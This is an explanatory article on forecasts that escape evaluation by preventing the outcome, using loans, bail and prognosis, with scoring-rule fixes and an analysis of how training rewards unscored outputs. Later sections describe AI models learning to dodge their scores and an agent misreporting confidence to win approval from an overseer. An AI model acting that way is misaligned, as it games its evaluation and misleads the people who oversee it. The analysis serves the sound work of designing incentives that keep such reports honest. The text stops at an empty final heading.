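# Predictions that avoid scoring by preventing the outcome from being observed

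## How a prediction can prevent its own test

People usually check a prediction by waiting to see what happens. This doesn't work when people act on the prediction in a way that prevents the outcome that would have tested it. For example, if a bank's statistical model predicts that a loan applicant will default and the bank turns her down, she has no loan to repay or default on. She might have paid every instalment on time, but neither the bank nor the people who built the model will find out.

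Medicine and business have the same problem. A hospital may reserve a treatment with severe side effects for the patients a model expects to live longest. Doctors then never see how the other patients would have done with it. A company that receives a poor sales forecast for a new product may drop the product, which leaves no sales figures to compare with the forecast.

### Predictions, decisions and scores

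A *prediction* here is usually a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that a loan applicant repays. The *outcome* is what happens, written as 1 if she repays and 0 if she defaults. A decision comes between the two and is easy to overlook. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that most automated systems in courts, hospitals and welfare offices are built and judged as if they only predicted, although they also change what officials do and therefore what happens to people.

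A *decision rule* turns predictions into an action. The simplest kind is a threshold, such as lending only if the predicted chance of repayment is at least 0.8. A rule can also involve chance. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a formal model in which the rule gives each available action a probability, and a threshold is the special case in which one action gets probability 1. An *influential forecast*, a term from the 1995 marketing study *The Forecaster's Dilemma*, is one that helps determine, through such a rule, whether anyone will test it.

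A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a prediction and the observed outcome into a score or payment. The standard example is squared error, also known as the Brier score. If the prediction is p and the outcome is y, the forecaster pays a penalty of (p − y)². Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, writing in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. (They also warn that some authors treat low scores as good and others flip the sign. Here a low penalty means a high score.)

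It takes one line of algebra to see why the rule works. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of repayment is q and reports p. With probability q the applicant repays and the penalty is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q she defaults and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which reflects how uncertain the case is. The other term is zero when the report matches the belief and positive otherwise. Moving the report 0.1 away from the belief worsens the expected score by 0.01. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) gives the same figure. Reporting one's true belief therefore gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

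Influential forecasts break that proviso. Under the bank's 0.8 threshold, the bank makes no loan after a report of 0.7, so there is no y to put into the formula. The forecaster still receives something in that case, even if it is only the absence of a penalty, and the proof above does not include this *no-score payoff*. Even an honest and perfectly informed forecaster expects a penalty of q(1 − q) on uncertain cases, which reaches 0.25 when the chances are even. The forecaster might therefore prefer that some of those cases never be tested.

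### Which mistakes anyone can see

Statisticians describe unobserved outcomes using *potential outcomes*. Each person has two: Y(1), the outcome if she received the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome if she did not. Only one of them happens, which is called the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Causal Inference* (2025) traces that name to Holland in 1986 and describes the whole field as a missing-data problem, since at least one potential outcome is missing for every unit.

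For a lender, what matters is whether the applicant would repay if she got the loan. Crossing that with the bank's decision gives four possibilities:

| | Would repay if given the loan | Would default if given the loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank accepts** | Right acceptance. The bank sees the repayments. | Wrong acceptance. The bank sees the default. |
| **Bank rejects** | Wrong rejection. The bank sees nothing. | Right rejection. The bank sees nothing. |

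The bank can tell the two cells in the top row apart, but not the two in the bottom row. Suppose it receives 1,000 applications and grants 800, and 40 of those borrowers default. It then knows that 5 percent of its acceptances were mistakes. But anywhere from 0 to 200 of its 200 rejections could have been mistakes, and its repayment records would be the same in every case.

The bottom row, rejected applicants, covers a sizeable share of people who apply for credit. The New York Fed's *Center for Microeconomic Data* put the overall rejection rate for US consumer credit over the preceding twelve months at 16.1 percent in its June 2026 survey, down from 23.1 percent a year earlier. Some of those rejected will have borrowed elsewhere, so a second lender could learn whether they repay, but the first lender's row stays blank unless it seeks out that information.

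Hiring has the same imbalance. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) points out that an employer can generally identify the weak employees it hired but not the good candidates it rejected. The paper suggests following the later careers of rejected candidates who were shortlisted, perhaps through LinkedIn. This would provide some evidence, but success at another firm is only a rough proxy for how someone would have done at this one.

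Missing outcomes also affect how much people trust their own judgment. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) review their 1978 formal model, in which a person acts on a judgment and then learns from the results. If most applicants would do well anyway, a manager who picks at random, with no motive to hide anything, will still see mostly successes and have no rejected candidates to compare them with. Being hired may itself help, through training or encouragement, which raises the success rate further. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions.

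### Missing outcomes and misleading ones

In the cases so far, the decision has left no outcome in the record. It can also leave an outcome that looks like a test of the prediction but isn't a fair one. There are four such cases to distinguish, though some overlap.

A judge who thinks a defendant is likely to skip trial keeps him in jail, so no one can observe whether he would have turned up if released. This is a *censored outcome*, meaning that it is missing from the record because of the decision. A dataset has *selective labels* when it records outcomes only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, such as release. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses bail as its leading example.

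*The decision determines which outcome is recorded.* *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most deaths after cardiac arrest follow a decision to withdraw life support because the prognosis is poor. The hospital records a death, and the prognosis appears to have been right. But the prognosis was about what would happen with continued care, Y(1) in the notation above, and the record shows what happened without it, Y(0). This is arguably worse than a blank, because an analyst who finds a blank at least knows that something is missing.

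To see more of the outcomes under continued care, Goetze and colleagues studied patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after cardiac arrest, and excluded anyone whose life support was withdrawn within four weeks. Of the 101 patients in the analysis, 33 had a good outcome a year later. That rate can't be assumed to apply to patients who die after withdrawal, because the test results of the 39 patients excluded for early withdrawal looked as bad as those of the patients who did poorly, or worse. The researchers therefore think a self-fulfilling prognosis is unlikely to be the main explanation for their results, but say they cannot rule it out. More direct evidence occasionally arises by accident. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, mentions documented cases of patients who survived and recovered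 well after doctors delayed withdrawal to allow organ donation.

*The prediction makes itself true.* *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for end-stage cancer. A medical centre wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those with the best predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours worse odds, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die sooner than before. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model ranks patients at least as well as it did before, so someone who monitored only its accuracy would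 think the deployment had succeeded.

This example also involves overwriting, but an overwritten outcome doesn't always mean the prediction was self-fulfilling. If a patient would have died even with full life support, withdrawing it overwrites the outcome, but the prognosis was already correct. A prediction is self-fulfilling only when the decision it prompts makes it correct and it would otherwise have been wrong.

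A prediction can make itself false. Suppose a model gives a patient a high risk of a heart attack, her doctor prescribes cholesterol-lowering drugs, and she has no heart attack. The prediction looks bad when compared with the outcome, even though it may have saved her life. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this pattern "beneficial self-defeating", and they worry that a hospital will see such a model's accuracy fall and withdraw it.

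*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers an AI system that accounts for how people will react to its output and looks for a prediction that will come true once they have read it. Because the prediction is chosen to come true, such a system benefits from being tested, whereas the forecaster who talks a company out of launching a product relies on the prediction never being tested.

### How a system comes to avoid tests

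If a model's low predictions keep going untested, the model may have learned to protect its score. There are at least two other explanations, and they call for different remedies.

*The scoring rule may reward avoidance.* Suppose a forecaster faces the squared-error penalty and thinks a new product has even odds of success. Suppose also that an honest report of 0.5 would get the product launched, with an average penalty of 0.25, while a report of 0.1 would get it cancelled. If a cancelled product carries no penalty, the forecaster does better by lying. People can face this pressure even without a scoring formula. *The Forecaster's Dilemma* observes that everyone sees the losses caused by optimistic forecasts, but nobody sees those caused by pessimistic ones.

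Penalizing untested forecasts does not solve every version of the problem. *General Truthfulness Characterizations* notes that when a company must choose one of several projects, an ordinary proper scoring rule fails to produce honest reports, because only the chosen project yields an outcome. Suppose an expert believes that project A has a 0.6 chance of success and project B a 0.1 chance, and the company picks the project with the higher forecast. If the expert reports both honestly, the company picks A and the expected penalty is 0.24. If the expert instead reports 0.05 for A, the company picks B and the expected penalty falls to 0.09. The expert is then scored only on the honest forecast for B, so the false forecast for A is never tested.

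*Its data may hide its errors.* Here training doesn't reward the model for refusing people, but the model never sees the cases that would correct it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a toy example in which every applicant would repay a loan. Nine in ten applicants belong to one group and one in ten to another. The bank's model happens to start out favouring the smaller group, so the bank lends only to that group, and all of its members repay. Retraining on those repayments, which give no sign of the mistake, makes the model as confident in the smaller group as its settings allow, and the bank goes on refusing the other nine-tenths of applicants. If the model had learned from everyone's outcomes, it would have ended up with no preference between the groups, and the bank would have lent to all of them.

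*The model's user may be acting on sound advice.* Suppose 100 applicants each have a 60 percent chance of default, the model reports that, and the bank refuses them all. The model and the bank have both done what they should, and all 100 outcomes are missing. About 40 of the applicants would have repaid, so about 40 of the refusals belong in the "wrong rejection" cell of the table, although the forecast was right. Even if someone could confirm a wrong rejection, it would therefore be weak evidence that the model had erred, and weaker evidence that it had cheated.

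A missing outcome alone is therefore not evidence of manipulation. The bank's file on a refused applicant contains a low prediction, a refusal and no outcome, whichever of the three explanations is correct. Telling them apart requires information from outside the file: what the predictor receives when there is no outcome, which past cases it learned from, and whether its predictions change when nobody can act on them. The last is hard to check in ordinary use. *Erasure events* are appealing partly because they make it easier to check. These are random events in which a prediction stays hidden from everyone and an automatic process scores it.

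## What the predictor receives when no outcome is observed

A forecaster advises a bank on a single loan applicant, and the bank lends only if she reports a chance of repayment above 0.6. From here on, r stands for her report, while q and y are still her belief and the outcome. Before she reports, she can expect

expected payoff = P(observed | r) × expected score + P(not observed | r) × no-score payoff,

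where the vertical bar means "given". In ordinary forecasting the outcome comes to light whatever she reports, so the first probability is 1 and the second term disappears. Under the bank's threshold, the first probability is 1 if r is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Her report therefore also decides which of the two payoffs she gets.

Often nobody has chosen what the predictor receives when there is no score. If the bank pays the predictor by score and records nothing for applicants it turns away, it has set that payoff to zero, perhaps without noticing.

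### Adding a constant to the score

Suppose the bank uses the squared-error score −(y − r)² and gives a score of 0 when it refuses a loan. A forecaster who believes an applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying, and reports 0.7, gets the applicant a loan and has an expected score of −0.21. If she reports 0.6 instead, the bank refuses the loan and she scores 0. Unless she is certain, an honest report that leads to a loan has a negative expected score, so she does best by getting everyone refused except the applicants she is sure about.

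The bank may then notice that it hardly lends to anyone, decide that its scores are too harsh, and add 1 to all of them. In ordinary forecasting this would not change her report, because the expected score of every possible report goes up by 1. Here she gets the extra 1 only if the bank lends. If she believes the probability of repayment is 0.5 and reports it honestly, the bank refuses the applicant and she scores 0. If she instead reports just above 0.6, she expects to score about 1 − 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.74. Even a forecaster who is certain of default would recommend the loan, because the same report would still score about 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

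In general, adding k to the score adds k × P(observed | r) to her expected payoff, which depends on r. This changes her choice exactly as subtracting k from the no-score payoff would. Adding k to both does not change her choice, because only the difference between them matters. Both versions of the bank's score are proper, yet one leads her to talk the bank out of good loans and the other leads her to talk it into bad ones.

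### Paying for rejections

The bank can repair this by choosing the score and the no-score payoff together. A convenient score is 2ry − r², which comes from Othman and Sandholm, whom Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, credits with the first formal treatment of a decision-maker who acts on expert forecasts. Since y is either 0 or 1, this score equals y − (y − r)². It is the squared-error score plus a bonus of 1 when the applicant repays. The forecaster's report has no effect on the size of the bonus, so the score is still proper. Its expected value is

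2rq − r² = q² − (r − q)²,

so an honest forecaster expects q².

Suppose the bank's threshold is c and it pays c² whenever it refuses a loan. If q is above c and she reports honestly, the bank makes the loan and she expects q², which is more than the c² she would get from a refusal. If q is below c and she reports honestly, the bank refuses and she gets c². To get the loan made, she would have to report more than c, and she would then expect less than q², which is itself less than c². Honesty is therefore optimal at any threshold. If c is 0.6, for example, the payment for a refusal is 0.36.

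The table compares the three schemes. Where the bank lends, it shows the most the forecaster can expect from a report above 0.6.

| Score on loans made | Payoff for a refusal | Belief 0.5: refused | Belief 0.5: loan made | Belief 0.7: refused | Belief 0.7: loan made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −(y − r)² | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 1 − (y − r)² | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 2ry − r² | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

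The bank wants to refuse the loan at 0.5 and grant it at 0.7, and only the last row gives the forecaster a reason to want both decisions.

The repair is weaker for rejected applicants than for accepted ones. Every report of 0.6 or less gives the forecaster the same 0.36, so if she believes the probability is 0.5, she loses nothing by reporting 0.2. The bank learns which side of the threshold her belief is on, which is enough to decide about this loan, but it shouldn't treat her low reports as precise estimates.

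Paying for refusals also seems to reward doing no work. Someone who knows nothing about the applicants can reject them all and collect 0.36 each time. The bank can avoid this by subtracting 0.36 from both payoffs, which, by the argument above, doesn't change the forecaster's choices. She then earns nothing for refusals, but she owes the bank 0.85 if she honestly reports 0.7 and the applicant defaults. If she can't afford such losses, the bank has to go back to paying for refusals.

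Economists have studied a similar problem in employment contracts. In *Is No News Bad News?*, Levitt and Snyder (1997) consider an agent who works on a project and privately receives an early signal of whether it will succeed. They conclude that a contract must reward the agent for reporting bad news. But they point out that if the employer cancels the project in response, nobody can know how it would have turned out, and the agent's pay depends less on how hard he worked at the start. In their model, the employer would, if it could, commit to continuing some projects that it expects to lose money.

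### Paying neighbours for loan advice

York, Dahleh and Parkes (2021), in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment*, work out such payments for a lender in a poor community, where few applicants have a credit history but their neighbours often know who is reliable. They cite a scheme in West Bengal that paid local agents according to repayment and had higher repayment rates than group lending in the same region. They ask how to pay several advisers so that each reports the probability she actually believes.

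They start with a truncated quadratic rule, which pays 1 − 2(y − r)² on loans made and nothing on refusals. This has the same fault as the bank's shifted score. With a threshold of 0.6, an adviser who believes 0.5 expects about 0.48 from reporting just above 0.6, but nothing from reporting honestly, because the loan is then refused. The obvious repair is to pay her c² + (1 − c)² for a refusal, which is what an honest adviser whose belief equals the threshold c would expect from a loan. Here that is 0.52, which removes the fault. An adviser who believes 0.5 prefers the 0.52 from a refusal to the 0.48 from exaggerating, and one who believes 0.7 prefers the 0.58 she expects from an honest report to 0.52.

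York and colleagues show that this compensation fails for thresholds below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, an adviser receives a score of 0.58 if the applicant is refused. If she believes the chance of repayment is 0.5, she expects only 0.50 from reporting honestly, so she reports a number below 0.3 to have the applicant refused. If she believes the chance is 0.1, she can report just above 0.3 and expect 0.74, so the loan is made. The lender therefore refuses the applicant who is more likely to repay and lends to the one who is less likely to.

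Squared error rewards confidence in either direction, so an honest forecaster expects the same score at 0.1 as at 0.9, and the lowest score at 0.5. This is a problem because a refusal payment can separate good applicants from bad only if the expected score rises with the chance of repayment from the threshold upwards. The q² in the previous rule always rises with that chance, so that rule works at any threshold.

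The restriction may not matter much for ordinary loans. A lender that loses the whole sum on a default would have to charge more than 100 percent interest to break even on borrowers who are more likely to default than repay. The restriction would matter for research projects or start-up investments, where most attempts fail and the few successes make up for the failures.

York and colleagues avoid it with a scoring rule that Robert Winkler proposed in 1994. The lender takes the score the adviser earned, subtracts the score she would have earned by reporting the threshold c, and rescales the result. An honest adviser then expects zero at the threshold and more than zero above it, so the lender should pay nothing for a refusal. Their version uses the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened.

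With a single adviser, this rule has a weakness that the c² payment lacks. A report just above the threshold earns or loses almost nothing, whether or not the borrower repays. At a threshold of 0.6, an adviser who believes 0.5 can report 0.601, get the loan made, and expect to lose less than 0.001, on a scale where a report of 1 earns 1 if the borrower repays. Under the c² payment, she would expect to lose 0.12 by telling the same lie. York and colleagues say that lenders have asked them to deal with advisers who misreport to help friends, and under this rule a very small favour would be enough to motivate the lie. An adviser can also end up owing a large amount. If she reports 0.99 and the borrower defaults, she owes about 7.2.

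### When advisers cannot see each other's reports

When there are several advisers, the lender combines their reports, for instance with a weighted average, and lends if the result is above c. York and colleagues apply the Winkler rule to each adviser with her own threshold, which is the lowest report she could have made and still secured the loan, given the others' reports. Because everyone reports at the same time, she doesn't know her threshold and can't aim just above it.

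The same uncertainty gives her a reason to be exact about applicants she thinks poorly of. With one adviser, she received the same reward for every report below the threshold. With several advisers, the others may be enthusiastic enough that the lender makes the loan anyway and scores her low report. York and colleagues require that, for each adviser and borrower, there is some chance the loan goes ahead even if the adviser reports zero, a condition they call a "grain of no veto". An honest report is then strictly better for her than any other.

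York and colleagues' scheme avoids a requirement that applies to decision markets, in which traders revise a public forecast one after another and someone then acts on it. Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a strict incentive for honesty in these markets requires a randomised decision rule with full support, meaning that every available action has some chance of being taken. The lender in the scheme never randomises. An adviser is unsure what the lender will do only because she doesn't know what the other advisers think, so the scheme depends on advisers not sharing their views with each other.

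It also requires that no adviser have too much influence. When the lender uses a weighted average and any combination of beliefs is possible, each adviser's weight must be below 1 − c. A threshold c of 0.6 therefore requires at least three advisers, and a threshold of 0.9 requires at least eleven.

### When there is only one loan to give

This assumes that the lender can fund every applicant who clears the threshold. York and colleagues show that the mechanism fails if the lender can't. In their example, three advisers assess two borrowers and the lender averages their reports. The lender has money for one loan, which it will make only if a borrower's average is above 0.5.

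| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Borrower 2 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

If everyone is honest, Borrower 1 gets the loan and Adviser 2 expects a payment of 0.07. If Adviser 2 instead reports zero for Borrower 1, that borrower's average falls to 0.43, Borrower 2 gets the loan, and Adviser 2's expected payment rises to 0.17. As with projects A and B earlier, the lender never tests the false report.

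Their fix is based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each participant pays for the effect of her bid on everyone else. An adviser receives a fixed amount, equal to her weight in the average, for each loan the borrower repays. At the time of the decision, she pays for any loss her reports imposed on the other advisers, as measured by their own reports.

The arithmetic for Adviser 2, whose weight is one third, shows why this works. Without her, neither borrower's total would reach 0.5, so the lender would keep its money, which counts as 0.5 in the mechanism. If she is honest, Borrower 1 gets the loan, and the other two advisers' weighted reports for Borrower 1 add up to 0.433. She pays the difference between that and 0.5, which is 0.067, and expects 0.133 from repayment, for a net gain of about 0.067. If she lies, Borrower 2 gets the loan, and the others' weighted reports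 add up to 0.267. She then pays 0.233 and expects 0.283 from repayment, for a net gain of 0.05. In both cases her net gain is the lender's own average for the funded borrower minus 0.5, so she now wants the loan to go to the borrower the lender prefers.

For this to make honesty strictly best, York and colleagues need at least three advisers, reports combined by a weighted average, and every weight below both c and 1 − c. Advisers may also have to pay in before any repayments are made. The lender can refund the largest charge an adviser could have faced, which guarantees that no adviser loses money. York and colleagues shrink all the payments to limit the cost of these refunds, but this also shrinks the reward for honesty.

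These results are theorems. A first deployment, with 100 farming borrowers in Uganda, was under way when the paper was written in August 2021, and the paper includes no repayment figures from it.

### Average scores over tested cases

Many organisations rank forecasters by average score instead of paying them by formula. They can only score cases with observed outcomes, so they leave the rest out of the average. This also sets a no-score payoff, which is in effect the forecaster's own average on the scored cases.

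Suppose the predictor has n scored cases with an average of A. A new case with score s moves the average to A + (s − A)/(n + 1), while an untested case leaves it at A. Testing therefore raises her expected average only if she expects to score above A, so an untested case is worth the same to her as a score of A.

Suppose a forecaster has an average squared-error penalty of 0.10 over 99 loans. An applicant she rates at 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21, which would raise her average to about 0.101. If she reports 0.6 instead, the bank refuses the loan and her average stays at 0.10. She gains in the same way by getting the bank to refuse any applicant she rates between 0.6 and about 0.89, although the bank wants to lend to all of them.

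Once she avoids those applicants, her average penalty falls below 0.10, and some applicants she used to accept would now be expected to raise it. Among applicants above 0.6, the one closest to the threshold always has a larger expected penalty than the average of those tested, so she can always improve her average by dropping that applicant. If she cares only about her average, she ends up recommending only the applicants she is surest of. Requiring a minimum number of scored cases would limit this. The bank could also remove the incentive by averaging 2ry − r² over every applicant, counting c² for each refusal.

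York and colleagues' scheme may have a version of this problem when it is used repeatedly. They suggest weighting each adviser by how much her past reports improved the group's forecasts, averaged over loans actually made. They note that weights based on previous rounds don't affect incentives in the current one, and their theorems cover a single round. But they prove that a larger weight makes an adviser better off, so an adviser who expects to take part again has some reason to steer the lender away from loans where her report would improve the forecast by less than her average.

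### What the payments take for granted

The c in the c² payment has to be the threshold the bank actually uses. Suppose the bank's costs fall and it starts lending above 0.5, but it still pays 0.36 for refusals. A forecaster who believes 0.55 expects about 0.30 from reporting honestly, so she reports 0.5 to get the 0.36. If the bank instead raises its threshold to 0.7 without changing the payment, a forecaster who believes 0.65 expects 0.42 from reporting just above 0.7. That is more than the 0.36 for a refusal, so she recommends the loan.

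The forecaster doesn't need to know the threshold. If the bank always pays the square of whatever threshold it applied, honesty is best for every possible threshold, so it is also best when she doesn't know which one applies. Boutilier makes a related point about experts who care which decision follows. The decision-maker can keep its policy secret beforehand, as long as the expert can check afterwards what it decided.

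The calculations so far also assume that she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares about her average payment and not how much it varies. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how a risk-averse analyst can prefer to misreport her belief even when everyone sees the outcome. Their analyst receives 100[1 − (r − y)²] and believes that a project has a 0.75 chance of success. Reporting 0.75 pays her 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers that.

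Paying for refusals strengthens this temptation, because the forecaster is then sure of a payment if the applicant is refused. Under the bank's repaired scheme, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it gets 0.91 if the applicant repays and loses 0.49 if he defaults. The average is 0.49, compared with a certain 0.36 for a refusal. Liu and Saona model caution with the utility function −e^(−θz), where z is the payment and a larger θ means more aversion to risk. With θ equal to 1, the forecaster values the gamble at about 0.26, which is less than the payment for a refusal, and so gets a good applicant refused.

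If the bank knows her utility function, it can choose payments so that her utility, instead of her income, follows the proper score. Liu and Saona attribute this observation to Fang and colleagues. The bank would have to convert the refusal payment in the same way. If it doesn't know her attitude to risk, it can pay her in chances of winning a fixed prize, a method Liu and Saona also describe. For example, it could add 1 to every payoff, halve the sum, and use the result as her probability of winning. A refusal would give her a 0.68 chance, and an honest report of 0.7 would give her an average chance of 0.745. She prefers the better chance of the same prize however much she dislikes risk.

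She must also have no stake of her own in the decision. Suppose that she gains 0.05 whenever the bank lends, perhaps because the applicant is her cousin. Under the c² payment, lying to get a loan made costs her 2c(c − q). At a threshold of 0.6, this is less than 0.05 if her belief is between about 0.56 and 0.6, so she gains by lying. Her lies therefore affect only applicants near the threshold, where a wrong decision costs the bank least.

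Boutilier proposes deducting the predictor's stake from her payment whenever the decision benefits her. His example is a weather forecaster with ties to the owner of a banquet hall, who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony outdoors. It rains or stays dry whatever the mayor decides, so the forecast can always be scored. But the deduction would work for the loan too, because it cancels the predictor's stake before she compares a loan with a refusal. If the decision-maker knows only a range of width δ for each stake, Boutilier shows that the predictor can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the decision-maker always picks the same point in the range, such as the bottom.

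Some of a predictor's interests are hard to deduct from its reward. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) considers an AI agent that asks permission to act without human review. Its training rewards it both for accurate confidence reports and for getting approval, and the overseer can't deduct the value of the approval. The accuracy score applies whether or not the overseer approves, so the agent can't use the decision to avoid being scored. The paper shows that the overseer can still make the right decisions by requiring a higher reported probability. In one example, the overseer wants to approve any action with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and approval is worth 0.09 to the agent in units of squared error. The overseer should require a report of 0.7, because an agent that believes 0.4 loses (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 by reporting 0.7. Agents with lower beliefs would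 lose more than approval is worth to them, so they don't claim 0.7, while those with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all do.

The same adjustment works for the forecaster with the cousin. If the bank keeps paying 0.36 for refusals but lends only on reports of about 0.82 or more, she recommends exactly the applicants she rates above 0.6. To set that threshold, the bank has to know the size of her stake, just as the overseer has to know how much the agent's training rewards approval. The bank also stops getting honest reports between 0.6 and 0.82. This does no harm if it uses her reports only to decide whether to lend, but if it also uses them to set interest rates, it will undercharge the riskiest borrowers it accepts.

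## Whether training teaches a model to avoid being scored

The forecaster in the previous section knows what she will be paid and picks her report accordingly. A machine-learning model starts with no such plan. Training makes many small adjustments to its *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output. Whether those adjustments push the model towards predictions that never get scored depends on what the training program does when an outcome is missing.

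### Supervised learning

In *supervised learning*, a model learns from cases with recorded outcomes. The training program computes a penalty for each case, such as (p − y)², where p is the prediction and y is the outcome, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. A bank's program drops the applicants the bank refused, because they have no y. For the others, it holds y fixed and calculates how the penalty would change if p were slightly different. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that a different p would have led the bank to refuse the applicant, which would have removed the penalty.

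Suppose the bank lends above 0.6, and the model predicts 0.61 for a group of applicants of whom 61 percent repay. Each repayment pushes the prediction up and each default pushes it down, and on average these changes cancel. A prediction of 0.59 would lead the bank to refuse the whole group, avoiding an average penalty of about 0.24 per applicant. But a single update doesn't reward the model for avoiding penalties by preventing outcomes from being observed. The bank can still go on refusing good applicants, as in the example where it lent only to the smaller group, but this happens because there is no repayment data from them to correct the predictions.

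### Reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. If an output prevents its own test, that affects the reward, so training can teach the model to produce such outputs.

A short calculation shows how. Let π(a) be the probability that the model gives output a. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which a small change of parameters raises a quantity fastest, so ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes a more likely. After output a earns reward R, a standard program moves the parameters by a small multiple of

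(R − b)∇log π(a).

Here b is the *baseline*, usually an average of recent rewards. Training makes an output more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below. Subtracting a fixed b reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all outputs sum to 1 and so the average of ∇log π(a) is Σπ(a)∇log π(a) = ∇Σπ(a) = ∇1 = 0.

Now let O be 1 if the outcome is observed and 0 if it is not, let S be the score when there is one, and let E denote an average. If the parameters affect a quantity X only through the choice of output, then E[X∇log π(a)] = ∇E[X]. Suppose the program records a reward of zero for every missing outcome. The average update is then

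E[(OS − b)∇log π(a)] = ∇E[OS],

so training raises the expected payoff from the previous section with the no-score payoff set to zero. If the program instead skips the update whenever the outcome is missing, the average update is

E[O(S − b)∇log π(a)] = ∇E[OS − Ob] = ∇E[OS + (1 − O)b].

The last step adds b, which has no gradient as long as the program holds it fixed. Training now treats an untested output as if it had received b.

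For example, suppose a model is trained with the squared-error score −(y − r)² and a baseline of −0.10. An applicant has a 0.7 chance of repaying a loan, and the model is equally likely to report 0.7 or 0.5. If it reports 0.7, he gets the loan and the model's average score is −0.21. If it reports 0.5, he is refused and there is no outcome to score. When missing outcomes count as zero, a refusal scores 0.10 above the baseline and a loan averages 0.11 below it, so on average the updates after loans and after refusals both make refusal more likely.

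Skipping the update after a refusal still moves the model towards refusing, about half as fast as before. A refusal then changes nothing, but the loan scores 0.11 below the baseline of −0.10 on average. That makes the report of 0.7 less likely, and refusal becomes more likely because the probabilities have to add up to 1. For an applicant with a 0.95 chance of repaying, the loan's expected score is about −0.05, which is worse than zero but better than the baseline, so recording zero favours refusing him and skipping favours the loan.

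Adding 1 to every score would reverse the zero method's bias, as it did for the human forecaster. It wouldn't affect skipping, because b would also rise by 1. Skipping has the same fault as ranking forecasters by their average score on tested cases, because b is usually an average of that kind.

### Recording zero or skipping the update

The choice between giving unscored episodes a reward of zero and skipping them came up in an online discussion of the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns a reward only when an erasure event has hidden its answer. Most of its answers go unscored. One participant warned that so many zeros could mislead the system so badly that it never learned anything. Another asked why the program shouldn't just skip those episodes. The first participant agreed that this would solve the problem, but had the impression that the design's proposer considered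 a zero equivalent to skipping, or at worst slower.

The proposer is right about the average update in this design. Answers are scored at random, so O doesn't depend on the answer. If one answer in 100 is scored, both methods push the system towards answers with a higher expected score, at one hundredth of the usual rate. With a baseline of zero, every individual update is the same under both methods.

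The critic has a point about noise, though. Suppose the average score is 0.8 and the baseline is the average recorded reward, 0.008. In 99 episodes out of 100, the program pushes against the system's answer by 0.008, and in the other it pushes in favour by 0.792. These pushes cancel out in the long run, but a short run may contain only the misleading ones against the system's answers.

Neither argument applies to the bank, where the output decides whether there will be a score. Skipping does not solve the problem in that case. The program would do better to record the payments from the previous section, which are 2ry − r² for loans and c² for refusals.

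Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, compared two ways of handling unseen rewards on a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant and lost 1 for watering a wet one, but the training program received these rewards only if the robot requested monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to learn the task and then stop requesting monitoring. When unseen rewards counted as zero, the robot requested monitoring all the time. This is partly because watering a dry plant recorded 0.8 with monitoring and zero without it, but that doesn't explain why the robot also requested monitoring when it was only moving about. When the program ignored unseen rewards, the robot requested monitoring only when watering.

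Their program estimates the value of each action instead of using the update rule above, so skipping doesn't set the no-score payoff exactly to b. Still, both methods produced worse policies than a third, in which a separate model learned to estimate the unseen rewards. Those estimates can be wrong, though, for kinds of plants that the robot never waters while monitored.

### Models that learned to avoid a score

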